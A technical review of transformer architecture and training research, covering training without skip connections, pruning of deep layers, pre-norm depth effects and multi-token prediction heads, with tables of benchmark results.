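The team trained all the models for 50,000 steps on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text. The table gives average percentage accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. After training, the team quantised the weights and activations, or rounded them to fewer bits, which saves memory and communication.

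| Bits for weights / activations | With skips, AdamW | With skips, KL Shampoo | Without skips, KL Shampoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 / 16 | 44.9 | 45.2 | 43.5 |
| 8 / 12 | 37.8 | 45.3 | 43.3 |
| 8 / 8 | 36.9 | 40.2 | 42.9 |
| 8 / 6 | 38.0 | 34.8 | 41.4 |

At full precision, the model without skips scores 1.7 points below the better of the two models with them. Guessing would score about 35% on these tests, so the margin over guessing is about a sixth smaller without skips. The model without skips also trained more slowly, at 1.70 steps per second compared with 4.77 for the model with skips and AdamW. Both trained for the same number of steps, so the gap would probably be wider at equal training time.

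The order reverses at low precision. Simple quantisation rounds every activation to a point on an evenly spaced grid that has to extend to the largest activation. If the largest activation is 100, an 8-bit grid has a spacing of about 0.8, which removes most of the detail in activations of around 1. If the largest is 4, the spacing is about 0.03. Without skips, each entry of the next layer's input is a mixture of many earlier entries, which dilutes any single extreme value. A skip connection copies the extreme value forward unchanged. The models with skips had far more extreme activations, even with KL Shampoo.

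These tests deliberately used a simple form of quantisation. The advantage also held with SmoothQuant, a method designed to handle extreme values, but stronger methods might reduce it.

### Can an optimiser stand in for a skip?

The residual-free language models became harder to train with AdamW as depth increased, but KL Shampoo and two related optimisers, SOAP and Muon, made them trainable. If the proposed change to a weight matrix has the singular value decomposition $U S V^\top$, Muon uses $U V^\top$ instead. Singular values of 100 and 0.1 both become 1, so the weak direction learns as fast as the strong one. This counteracts the bad conditioning that skip connections normally limit.

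Preserving good starting values also helps. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues compared single steps of an idealised version of Muon and a simple stand-in for AdamW that changes every weight by the same amount, up or down. Starting from a nearly orthogonal matrix, the bound on the distortion is proportional to the learning rate $\eta$ for Muon and to about $\eta\sqrt{d}$ for the stand-in, where $d$ is the width. At a width of 1,024, the second bound is 32 times as large. These bounds apply to simplified rules. In practice, Muon ran almost as fast as AdamW but converged to a higher loss than KL Shampoo.

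Huang (2026), in *Muon as a Residual Connection*, makes the stronger claim that Muon acts as an implicit skip connection. A skip around a linear layer changes its matrix from $W$ to $W + I$. Since $I$ could be replaced by any other orthogonal matrix, and every Muon step adds an orthogonal matrix, Huang sees the two as having similar effects. Huang tested this by training two linear layers of width 64 to learn a random matrix. When both layers trained together, using Muon for the first reduced the number of steps from 13,054 to 11,535. In another version, Huang trained one layer alone, then froze it and trained the other. The second stage took 13,321 steps after Muon and 13,436 after ordinary gradient descent, a difference of less than 1%.

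Huang calls this an analogy, not an equivalence, and it is a loose one. A skip connection adds the same full-sized matrix at every forward pass, including the first, while Muon adds small matrices that differ from step to step. A sum of orthogonal matrices is also generally not orthogonal. The two-layer experiment has no version with a skip connection for comparison. The residual-free language models are better evidence that Muon can partly replace skip connections, but they also needed orthogonal starting values.

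### Taking a skip connection out of a finished model

In the chain of twenty weights, each skip could be merged into its weight after training because multiplying by a weight is linear. RepVGG could also merge its skip branches because they ran alongside linear filters. A feed-forward part contains a non-linear function, so its skip is harder to merge.

Mijoski and Karbevski (2026), in *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?*, ask when a feed-forward layer with a skip has an exact equivalent of the same width without one. For layers without biases, they need new weights $V$ such that

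$$x + W_{\text{down}}\, \sigma(W_{\text{up}}\, x) = V_{\text{down}}\, \sigma(V_{\text{up}}\, x) \quad \text{for every } x .$$

Many current language models use gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two functions of the input together. No choice of weights lets such a layer reproduce the contribution of a skip connection. Near zero, a gated layer's output shrinks with the square of its input, so an input 100 times smaller gives an output about 10,000 times smaller, while the skip connection's contribution becomes only 100 times smaller. The same is true of layers that use squared ReLU, of whole stacks of these layers, and of wider replacements.

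With ordinary ReLU, the skip connection can sometimes be absorbed. For example, $x - \text{ReLU}(x)$ equals $-\text{ReLU}(-x)$, so one hidden unit can compute this without the skip. But $x - 0.9\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ is nonzero on both sides of zero, so one hidden unit can't compute it without the skip.

The general rule comes from splitting ReLU into two pieces, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac12 |z| + \tfrac12 z$. Reversing the sign of a unit's input weights leaves the first piece alone and reverses the second. The layer can therefore absorb its skip if there is a set $S$ of hidden units for which

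$$W_{\text{down}}[:,S]\; W_{\text{up}}[S,:] = -I ,$$

because reversing exactly those units adds $x$ to the output. For almost all weights, this is the only way. The set needs at least $d$ units, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream, and the weights have to satisfy $d^2$ equations exactly. Weights that do so have measure zero, so a trained layer will practically never have them by chance. GELU follows the same rule. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, had earlier proved the ReLU case.

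For ReLU and GELU, $d$ extra hidden units are generally enough to absorb the skip connection, which makes a layer with the usual $4d$ units a quarter wider. Removing the skip connection this way would leave the function unchanged but make the network larger.

This analysis leaves out normalisation, which adds an obstacle. In a pre-norm model, the feed-forward part receives the normalised vector, while the skip carries the original. Normalisation discards the original vector's length, so no feed-forward part, however wide, could reproduce the original. The feed-forward part could absorb the skip only if normalisation were removed first, as Baroni and colleagues did in GPT-2. To absorb the skip around attention, an attention layer would also have to copy its input in full. That would take about as many additional heads as the layer already has, all attending only to the current position, but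 a softmax can't put exactly all its weight on one position when others are available.

Recovery training has an easier task because it needs only a similar loss, not an identical function. The theorem doesn't rule out a good recovery, since two layers can approximate each other closely without being equal. But the training results above give some reason for doubt. Deep networks without skips needed carefully chosen starting values, and the weights of a model that has learned to add small corrections to a residual stream are unlikely to be good starting values. All the residual-free runs described here lacked skips from the first step, so they don't show what happens when skips are removed from a trained model.

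On this evidence, skip connections are close to the reverse of rotary embeddings. Training can work without them if it uses different starting values and a different optimiser, though it takes longer and the model is somewhat less accurate, but a model that learned with them probably depends on them. If recovery training can't repair the damage from removing them, a model trained without skips will perform better than one whose skips were removed after training. By the definition used here, skips would then be needed for prediction but not for learning, although they make learning far easier.

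The formula that *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* uses for weighted skips suggests a way to check. It gives the layer's output as

$$\alpha X + \sqrt{1 - \alpha^2}\; A X W_V ,$$

so a researcher could lower $\alpha$ gradually to zero during recovery training, as Yang and colleagues did with their positional bias, and give a model trained without skips the same total compute. If the faded model ended up better, the skips would have left behind weights that training without them does not find.

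## Deep layers that can be deleted

A transformer still runs when a whole layer is missing, because its skip connections carry the residual stream past it unchanged. Researchers have deleted up to half the layers of large language models with little effect on some multiple-choice tests. Those layers may have helped training and then become unnecessary, or training may never have made good use of them, as Wang and Tu's experiment with resetting sub-layers hinted for translation models. Much of the evidence on deep layers fits the second explanation, although other tests show that the layers do more than the multiple-choice scores suggest.

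### Choosing the layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for runs of layers that barely change the direction of the residual stream. If $x^{(\ell)}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ at the last token of a text, the angular distance across $n$ layers is

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos \left( \frac{x^{(\ell)} \cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x^{(\ell)} \rVert \, \lVert x^{(\ell+n)} \rVert} \right).$$

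The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are perpendicular. For each $n$, the researchers deleted the $n$ consecutive layers with the smallest average distance. These were mostly deep layers, but did not include the last one, which usually changes the stream a lot.

Recovery training ran for only 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. It used QLoRA, which freezes the model's weights at 4-bit precision and trains small matrices added to them.

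The main test was MMLU, a set of knowledge questions with four options each. As more layers were deleted, accuracy stayed nearly flat and then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came when about 45–55% of the layers had been deleted in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Recovery training changed these scores only modestly.

Recovery training made a much larger difference to the loss on ordinary text than to MMLU accuracy. Before recovery training, the loss jumped towards the level of guessing at about the same point as MMLU accuracy collapsed, but afterwards it rose slowly and steadily as more layers were deleted. Recovery training also made the choice of layers less important. Deleting the deepest layers except the last worked badly before recovery training, but almost as well as the angular method after it.

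### Tasks that suffer first

The flat MMLU scores don't carry over to every test. Removing any layers from Llama-2-70B lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Its accuracy held up on a version of MMLU where the model writes out its reasoning first. Gromov and colleagues infer that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge, and that answer length doesn't explain the drops. But writing out the reasoning lowered the intact model's MMLU accuracy from about 69% to 43%, so this version may be a poor test of useful reasoning.

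Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, compared the two kinds of task after stronger recovery training. They deleted a quarter of the layers from instruction-tuned models and fine-tuned the rest on answers that the intact model had written. Llama-3.1-8B kept about 91% of its original score on multiple-choice tests in its best run, but only 63% on tasks where it had to write an answer, such as maths and code. (The first number flatters the pruned model, because guessing alone earns part of a multiple-choice score.)

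They then made recovery easier by training all the weights on GSM8K's training problems. Before this training, the pruned Llama scored 0.9% and the pruned Qwen 2.1%.

| Model | GSM8K, intact | GSM8K, pruned and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 11.3% |

Errors that build up over a long answer are only part of the cause. Shrestha and colleagues deleted one layer at a time and tested models on the first token of the answer to sums like (7 + 5) − 6. Deleting certain layers near the middle of Llama made it much worse at these sums, and deleting many of the same layers also lowered its GSM8K scores. Other deletions left models unable to balance parentheses in code. Summarisation held up well.

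More recovery training might still repair the damage. The most extensive case Shrestha and colleagues examined is a public 4-billion-parameter model that Nvidia made by deleting half of Llama 3.1's layers and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half of its baseline. That model differs from the others in too many ways for a clean comparison, and they don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

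Multiple-choice tests can hide this kind of damage. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested a model on questions it could answer both with and without a list of options. After pruning, the model often still chose the right option but no longer produced the answer without the list. Many deep layers are therefore needed for prediction on some tasks, at least with the amounts of recovery training tried so far.

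### What the later layers do

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examines what later layers contribute, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. Layer outputs become abruptly smaller relative to the residual stream around the middle of the network and stay small until the last few layers.

Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on what the layers after it computed, and almost none on the computation for later tokens. But it changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The second half seems to adjust the next-token probabilities without producing intermediate results that other layers build on.

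If models used depth to work through problems step by step, harder problems should involve later layers more. To test this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell \, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell},$$

where $e_\ell$ measures how much skipping layer $\ell$ affects later tokens. If only layers 10 and 30 matter, and the first matters three times as much, the score is 15. The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts that a question combined. The samples were small, with 20 examples per level.

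They also trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes, trained in different ways, underuse their depth, though it describes its measures as somewhat unstable.

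Small changes to the probabilities may be worth having because they lower the training loss. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that loss in language models falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because similar layers average out one another's errors. If part of the loss is $c/L$ for a model with $L$ layers, going from 32 layers to 24 raises that part by a third. Every layer therefore helps a little, though no single layer is essential. This would fit the slow, steady rise in loss that Gromov and colleagues saw after recovery training.

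The training objective may also discourage deeper computation. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers on maths problems and found that the models used later layers for later steps. The models used more of their layers on the answer when the loss excluded the question, which is mostly unpredictable.

### How pre-norm weakens later layers

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that the pre-norm design is why deep layers can be deleted. They trained two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalise. In the pre-norm model, deleting almost any single layer after the first did little harm. In the post-norm model, deleting deep layers did the most harm, and the early layers were dispensable.

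Their explanation starts from the growth of the residual stream in pre-norm models. If, as in the earlier calculation about warm-up, the token embedding and each layer's output are independent and have variance 1, the stream entering layer $\ell$ has variance $\sigma_\ell^2 = \ell$. The layer adds a vector only $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ as long as the stream, or one eighth as long in layer 64.

If the layer adds $f_\ell(\text{LN}(x_\ell))$ to the stream, its derivative is

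$$\frac{\partial x_{\ell+1}}{\partial x_\ell} = I + \frac{\partial f_\ell}{\partial \, \text{LN}(x_\ell)} \, \frac{\partial \, \text{LN}(x_\ell)}{\partial x_\ell} .$$

Normalisation divides by $\sigma_\ell$, so the last factor is proportional to $1/\sigma_\ell$. As the stream grows, the second term shrinks and the derivative approaches the identity $I$. For the whole network, Sun and colleagues bound the size of the derivative by

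$$\prod_\ell \left( 1 + \frac{A}{\sigma_\ell} + \frac{B}{\sigma_\ell^2} \right),$$

with constants $A$ and $B$. If $\sigma_\ell^2$ grows exponentially, the factors approach 1 so fast that the product stays below a fixed number however many layers there are.

The paper proves only that the variance grows at most exponentially, though its summary presents exponential growth as the actual rate. Up to constants, its formula for the variance amounts to $\sigma_{\ell+1}^2 \approx \sigma_\ell^2 + \sigma_\ell$, which grows like $\ell^2/4$. At that rate, layers still approach the identity with depth, but more slowly than under exponential growth, and the bound on the whole network keeps rising.

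Training could offset the growth by making the later layers' outputs larger, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages this. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) suggests that the learned scale in layer normalisation partly compensates instead.

### Rescaling the later layers

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. It lowered perplexity from 17.02 to 15.71 in a model with 1 billion parameters, and lowered loss from 2.69 to 2.50 in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. In the 130-million-parameter model, the variance at the last layer reached about 25 instead of 175, and deleting single deep layers did more harm than it did without the scaling. On this evidence, rescaling made the deep layers more useful.

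The theory doesn't explain why it should. In the simple calculation above, layer 64 changes the stream by 0.125 of its length. If shrinking a layer's input shrinks its output in proportion, rescaling divides the output of layer 64 by 8. It also reduces the variance of the stream from 64 to about 5.7, but this isn't enough to compensate, so layer 64 now changes the stream by only 0.05 of its length. Rescaling therefore brings deep layers *closer* to the identity at the start of training. Any benefit must come from what happens later in training, when most of the variance builds up.

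Smaller starting weights alone achieved much of the improvement that LayerNorm Scaling did. At 250 million parameters, perplexity was 21.92 with ordinary pre-norm, 20.98 with smaller starting weights and 20.35 with LayerNorm Scaling. The methods all used the same learning rate at each model size, so tuning it separately for each method could change the gaps.

An independent test was less favourable to LayerNorm Scaling. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained 24-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. They compared LayerNorm Scaling with two methods that start with a shallow model and repeatedly insert copies of its middle layers during training. All four models in the table finish with the same depth.

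| Training method | Loss | Maths word problems | Synthetic reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% |
| Grown (MIDAS) | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| Grown (LIDAS) | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

LayerNorm Scaling didn't lower the loss, and the model trained with it relied on its late layers even less than the ordinary model did. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, found that LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers even with its own best learning rate.

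The grown models relied more on their late layers. On one reasoning task, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving through the last layer. Skipping late layers also hurt their performance more than it hurt the ordinary model's. Training the same architecture differently can therefore make better use of its depth, which is the best evidence that ordinary training leaves deep layers under-used. But the grown models' loss was no lower, and after extra training on mathematical text, the better grown model's lead on word problems shrank to 1.3 percentage points (24.6% against 23.3%).

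### Shallower models trained from scratch

Comparing a pruned model with an equally shallow one trained from scratch helps show whether the deleted layers had helped the others learn. In one case, Xu and colleagues pruned a model from 32 layers to 16. A 16-layer model trained from scratch on the same total number of tokens used less compute, yet had lower perplexity and higher average accuracy (66.2% compared with 64.4%).

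Equal compute would probably have widened the gap. By the definition used here, the 16 deleted layers were not needed for learning. This result doesn't show whether the same is true of smaller cuts, because removing half the layers may destroy much of what the remaining ones had learned. The result also comes from a single comparison.

In *When Attention Collapses* (2024), Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues report results that seem to point the other way. They built a 16-layer model by taking the first layers of a trained 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, then training and extending them. It matched the 24-layer model's loss and did at least as well as a 16-layer model trained from scratch for twice the usual number of steps. Extra compute may explain this. Measured in layers times steps, the model with inherited layers used at least 24 + 12 + 16 = 52 units, including the original model's training,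 while the model trained from scratch used 32.

Their other experiment supports the view that deep layers learn little. They initialized a 4-layer model with four consecutive layers from a trained 12-layer GPT-2. Layers 1–4 and 5–8 gave it a good start, but layers 9–12 were hardly better than random weights. In those last layers, every position attended in almost the same way. Layers 9–12 received unfamiliar inputs at the bottom of the new model, but so did layers 5–8.

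Another way to test whether layers help the rest of the network learn is to add them late in training. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) trained a shallow model for 80% of the steps before expanding it to full depth. The final loss was similar to that of a model trained at full depth throughout, though sometimes slightly higher. The extra layers are evidently not needed for most of training.

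### Results that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would delete a modest share of layers, since removing that many seems to do little harm. For example, researchers could train a 32-layer model, delete 8 layers, give the rest recovery training, and compare the result with a 24-layer model trained from scratch. Both models would get the same total compute, and the 24-layer model would have a separately tuned learning rate and several seeds. If the pruned model had the lower loss, the deleted layers would have helped the others to learn. No published study appears to have made this comparison at equal compute.

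Even if the pruned model did no better than the 24-layer one, the intact 32-layer model might still use the deleted layers for prediction. Those layers would count as wasted if the intact model also did no better than the 24-layer model at equal compute, on written maths and code as well as on loss. To show that training was at fault, rather than that 24 layers were enough, researchers would have to train the 32-layer architecture in another way and get a better model that performs noticeably worse when its deep layers are deleted. The grown models of Kapl and colleagues come close to this on reasoning tasks, but not on loss.

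## Prediction heads that are used only in training

It is uncertain whether deep layers help training before researchers delete them. Multi-token prediction is a clearer case, because engineers can delete its extra output modules after training without changing the model's next-token predictions. These modules predict tokens further ahead. Their losses are added to the main loss, so their gradients change the layers they share with the rest of the model. Large models trained this way tend to write better code, while small ones tend to predict ordinary text worse.

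### The combined loss

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, attached $n$ prediction heads to a shared trunk of transformer layers. (These are not attention heads. Each one is a whole transformer layer.) Let $z_t$ stand for everything the trunk has computed up to position $t$. Head $i$ predicts the token $i$ places ahead:

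$$p_i(\,\cdot \mid z_t) = \text{softmax}\bigl(U f_i(z_t)\bigr),$$

where $f_i$ is the head's own layer and $U$ is the unembedding matrix, which all the heads share. The loss is

$$L = L_1 + \lambda \sum_{i=2}^{n} L_i , \qquad L_i = -\sum_t \log p_i(x_{t+i} \mid z_t),$$

where $L_1$ is the usual next-token loss and $\lambda$ is the weight of the extra losses, here 1. The gradient for a trunk weight $w$ is therefore

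$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L_1}{\partial w} + \lambda \sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial w} .$$

The next-token probabilities $p_1$ depend only on the trunk, $f_1$ and $U$. Deleting $f_2$ to $f_n$ after training does not change these probabilities, so $a_{\text{kept}}$ equals $a_{\text{removed}}$. Any lasting benefit of training with the extra heads must therefore come from their effect on the remaining weights.

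### Coding gains in larger models

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes on at least 91 billion tokens of code. For two sets of short Python problems, the table shows the percentage that the models solved in one attempt using only the next-token head.

| Parameters | MBPP, one head | MBPP, four heads | HumanEval, one head | HumanEval, four heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
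| 0.6 billion | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 3 billion | 11.1 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 26.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 | 14.1 | 15.8 |

Each extra head replaced one layer of the trunk, to keep the number of parameters equal. After the extra heads are deleted, the four-head model has three fewer layers than the ordinary one, so the larger models improved despite having fewer layers. Small models usually have fewer layers to begin with, which may explain some of their worse results.

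The benefit also remained after the extra heads were removed. When Gloeckle and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on competition problems, the best results came from deleting the extra heads first and then training on next-token prediction alone. Adding the heads late, by fine-tuning Llama 2 with four heads on 200 billion tokens of code, brought no significant improvement.

Results on ordinary text were mixed. In models with 7 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, predicting two tokens made no difference on multiple-choice tests, and predicting four made the scores slightly worse. On GSM8K, the two-token model scored higher than the one-token model after 200 billion tokens but lower after 500 billion. Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that the extra loss helps a model learn a skill when data are limited but hinders the model once it has that skill.

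Their experiment on induction is consistent with this. They trained small models on children's stories and tested whether the models could complete a made-up name that had already appeared. Predicting two tokens helped a lot in models with up to 30 million parameters (not counting embeddings), but not in models with 100 million or more. When they added books to the training data, which made induction useful earlier, the advantage disappeared in all but the two smallest models.

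### The DeepSeek-V3 ablation

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a different design, in which the extra modules work in sequence. The first module takes the trunk's vector $h_i$ at position $i$ and the embedding of the token that actually comes next, and combines them:

$$h_i' = M \, [\,\text{norm}(h_i)\,;\ \text{norm}(\text{Emb}(x_{i+1}))\,],$$

where $M$ is a learned matrix and the semicolon joins two vectors end to end. One transformer layer processes the result, and the shared unembedding matrix turns it into a prediction of $x_{i+2}$. A further module would take this module's output and the embedding of $x_{i+2}$, and predict $x_{i+3}$. Unlike Gloeckle's extra heads, these modules know the tokens in between. In DeepSeek-V3, the extra loss had a weight of 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion.

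DeepSeek tested the method by adding one module to each of two smaller models and deleting it before evaluation. The trunk kept all its layers, so each final network had the same architecture as one trained without the extra loss. One model had 15.7 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, while the other had 228.7 billion parameters and trained on 540 billion tokens.

| Test | 15.7 billion, without | 15.7 billion, with | 228.7 billion, without | 228.7 billion, with |
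|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the Pile (bits per byte) | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.657 |
| HumanEval | 20.7% | 26.8% | 44.5% | 53.7% |
| MBPP | 35.8% | 36.8% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| GSM8K | 25.4% | 31.4% | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| MMLU | 50.0% | 53.3% | 67.5% | 66.6% |

The loss hardly changed, so on that measure the module was not needed for learning. The largest gains were on HumanEval, but that test has only 164 problems, so they amount to 10 more solved problems for the smaller model and 15 for the larger one. These results apparently come from single runs, and MBPP, which also tests coding, improved by a point or less. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that the ablation ignores the module's extra training time, so the training budgets were not quite equal. However, a single added layer adds little compute to a large model, so this probably explains little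 of the gain.

### Faster decoding is a separate benefit

Developers often keep the extra heads because these heads can speed up text generation. In speculative decoding, the heads guess the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. Gloeckle and colleagues generated code three times as fast this way. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the main model accepts 80 to 90% of the module's guesses, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

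This benefit doesn't require the shared layers to have learned anything from the extra heads. *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2025) shows experimentally that a model can have one of the two benefits without the other. In one of the paper's schedules, training starts with several prediction heads and removes them one at a time until only the next-token head is left. The table gives the loss of 1.3-billion-parameter models in bits per byte. Some models read ordinary tokens and others read single bytes.

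| Training | Ordinary tokens | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token head only | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Four heads throughout | 1.19 | 1.16 |
| Four heads, removed one at a time | 1.12 | 1.12 |

Removing the heads during training gave better predictions than keeping them, but it barely sped up models that read ordinary tokens. Keeping all four heads gave the largest speed-up.

Among the byte-level models, the one with extra heads that were later removed also did better than the one that never had them. Each extra byte-level head adds only 0.6 million parameters, so the two models used nearly equal compute. The evidence is only suggestive, because the models were trained on a small dataset with one shared learning rate and apparently one seed. Aynetdinov and Akbik suggest that a small model can learn to predict several bytes ahead more easily than several ordinary tokens, each of which carries more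 meaning.

### Why the extra loss can hurt

Later work confirms that small models often perform worse when trained with extra prediction heads. *KORMo* (2025), a Korean language-model project, found that next-token training gave a higher average score than DeepSeek's method at about a billion parameters. Teoh (2026) attributes part of the drop in performance to noise in the gradient in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*.

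Suppose an extra head at position $t$ predicts token $x_{t+2}$ with probabilities $p$. One position later, the main head predicts the same token with probabilities $q$, having seen one more token. If $x$ is 1 for the actual token and 0 for all others, the gradient that enters the extra head is

$$U^\top (p - x) = U^\top (p - q) + U^\top (q - x) .$$

Say $p$ gives "cat" a probability of 0.4 and $q$ gives it 0.7. The entry for "cat" in $p - q$ is −0.3, whichever word comes next. In $q - x$ it is −0.3 if the word is "cat" and 0.7 if it isn't. If 0.7 is the true probability, these average out at

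$$0.7 \times (-0.3) + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0 .$$

The term $p - q$ pulls the extra head towards the better-informed prediction $q$, while $q - x$ is mostly random noise once the main head predicts well. In models with 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the part from $q - x$ made up about 80% of the extra gradient that reached the trunk. A small step along this part raised the next-token loss, while a step along the part from $p - q$ lowered the loss.

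Teoh then trained models without the noisy part in the trunk and extra heads. The results below are for models with 1.2 billion parameters. For the last three rows, Teoh deleted the extra heads and fine-tuned the models on next-token prediction.

| | Next-token head only | Three extra heads | Three extra heads, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on educational web text | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
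| Average accuracy on eight tests | 56.8% | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| HumanEval, best of 64 attempts | 39.0% | 40.9% | 43.9% |
| GSM8K | 47.7% | 48.6% | 49.7% |
| MATH-500 | 24.8% | 23.2% | 25.0% |

Removing the noise eliminated almost half of the increase in perplexity. The increase in loss from the standard method also shrank with model size, from 0.048 nats at 167 million parameters to 0.030 at 1.2 billion, which fits DeepSeek's finding of no increase in much larger models. However, all the models were trained on the same number of tokens, and the extra heads raised the computation per token by 26%. With equal compute, the ordinary model could have trained on about a quarter more text, which might have cancelled gains this small.

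Training the model to make fewer distant predictions can also reduce the noise. *AdaMTP* (2026) leaves out any that would cross a boundary in meaning. It also trains the new heads first, with the rest of the model frozen, and then trains everything together. This may avoid the shock that Gloeckle and colleagues blamed for their result with Llama 2.

Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP*, trained a model with a small network that predicts the vectors the model's own middle layers will produce a few tokens later, rather than the future tokens themselves. They discarded this network after training. They compared LightMTP with three standard versions of multi-token prediction at about 1.5 billion parameters, with at least three seeds each. All three standard versions predicted text worse than the ordinary model, although they trained on 12 to 21% more tokens, while the main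 versions of LightMTP did about as well as the ordinary model. But on Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the best standard version of multi-token prediction solved 58.9%, LightMTP 56.7% and the ordinary model 46.4%. Whether the extra heads help therefore depends partly on whether the test measures text prediction or planning.

### How an extra head can teach planning

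In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this advantage in a simpler task. The input lists the links of a graph in which two paths lead away from a start node, then gives the goal and the start. The model must write out the path to the goal. Accuracy stayed at chance level, 50%, with ordinary training, but reached 100% with one extra head and half a million examples, even though the model still used only its next-token head to answer.

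One cause is a shortcut available during training. The model sees the correct path so far, so after the first step, which requires a choice, it can predict each node by following the only link from the last one. Predicting two nodes ahead makes this shortcut less useful. But multi-token prediction usually also did better on trees that branch at every node, where the shortcut doesn't work.

For a fuller explanation, Huang and colleagues analysed a two-layer transformer and paths of three nodes. Suppose the links are 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, the goal is 0 and the start is 3. The input is then 3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3, and the next node should be 6. The trained model works backwards:

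1. In the first layer, the last position attends to the token before it, which is the goal, 0. The 0 in the link 6→0 likewise attends to the 6 before it.
2. In the second layer, the last position looks for the goal among the links, finds that 0, and copies what the first layer stored there, which is 6.

Ordinary training doesn't find this solution. The second layer starts by attending equally to every position, so the gradient passing through it trains the first layer to attend to the list positions where the answer might be. The answer is never the token just before the last position, so the gradient pushes attention away from the position the solution needs.

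The extra head must predict the node after next, which is always the goal. In the analysis, this head reads the first layer's output directly, so its gradient bypasses the second layer and trains the first layer to attend to the previous token. The second layer can then learn to find the matching link. Ordinary training fails here even though the network could represent the solution, as also happened with the plain chain of twenty weights.

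The proof covers an idealised version of training, in which several of the weights are fixed and the two layers are trained one after the other. However, Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer on larger graphs.

### Why attention heads are a different case

These experiments show that a part can help a model learn purely through its gradient. *Joint Training of Multi-Token Prediction in Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Coefficient Calibration* (2026) notes that the extra modules have no effect on the main model when that gradient is blocked. In reinforcement learning, letting the gradient of the modules' usual loss reach the main model made it worse.

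The same can't be inferred about ordinary attention heads, which can also affect learning by giving later layers information to work with. Multi-token prediction gives the model new targets, whereas a spare attention head only passes back gradients from the loss the model already has. The benefit of multi-token prediction may come from its targets rather than from more gradient pathways.

Temporary heads that predict the same thing as the main output are a closer comparison. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) is an extreme case. It divides a transformer into blocks, gives every block except the last a temporary head, and trains each of these blocks to predict the next token through its head.

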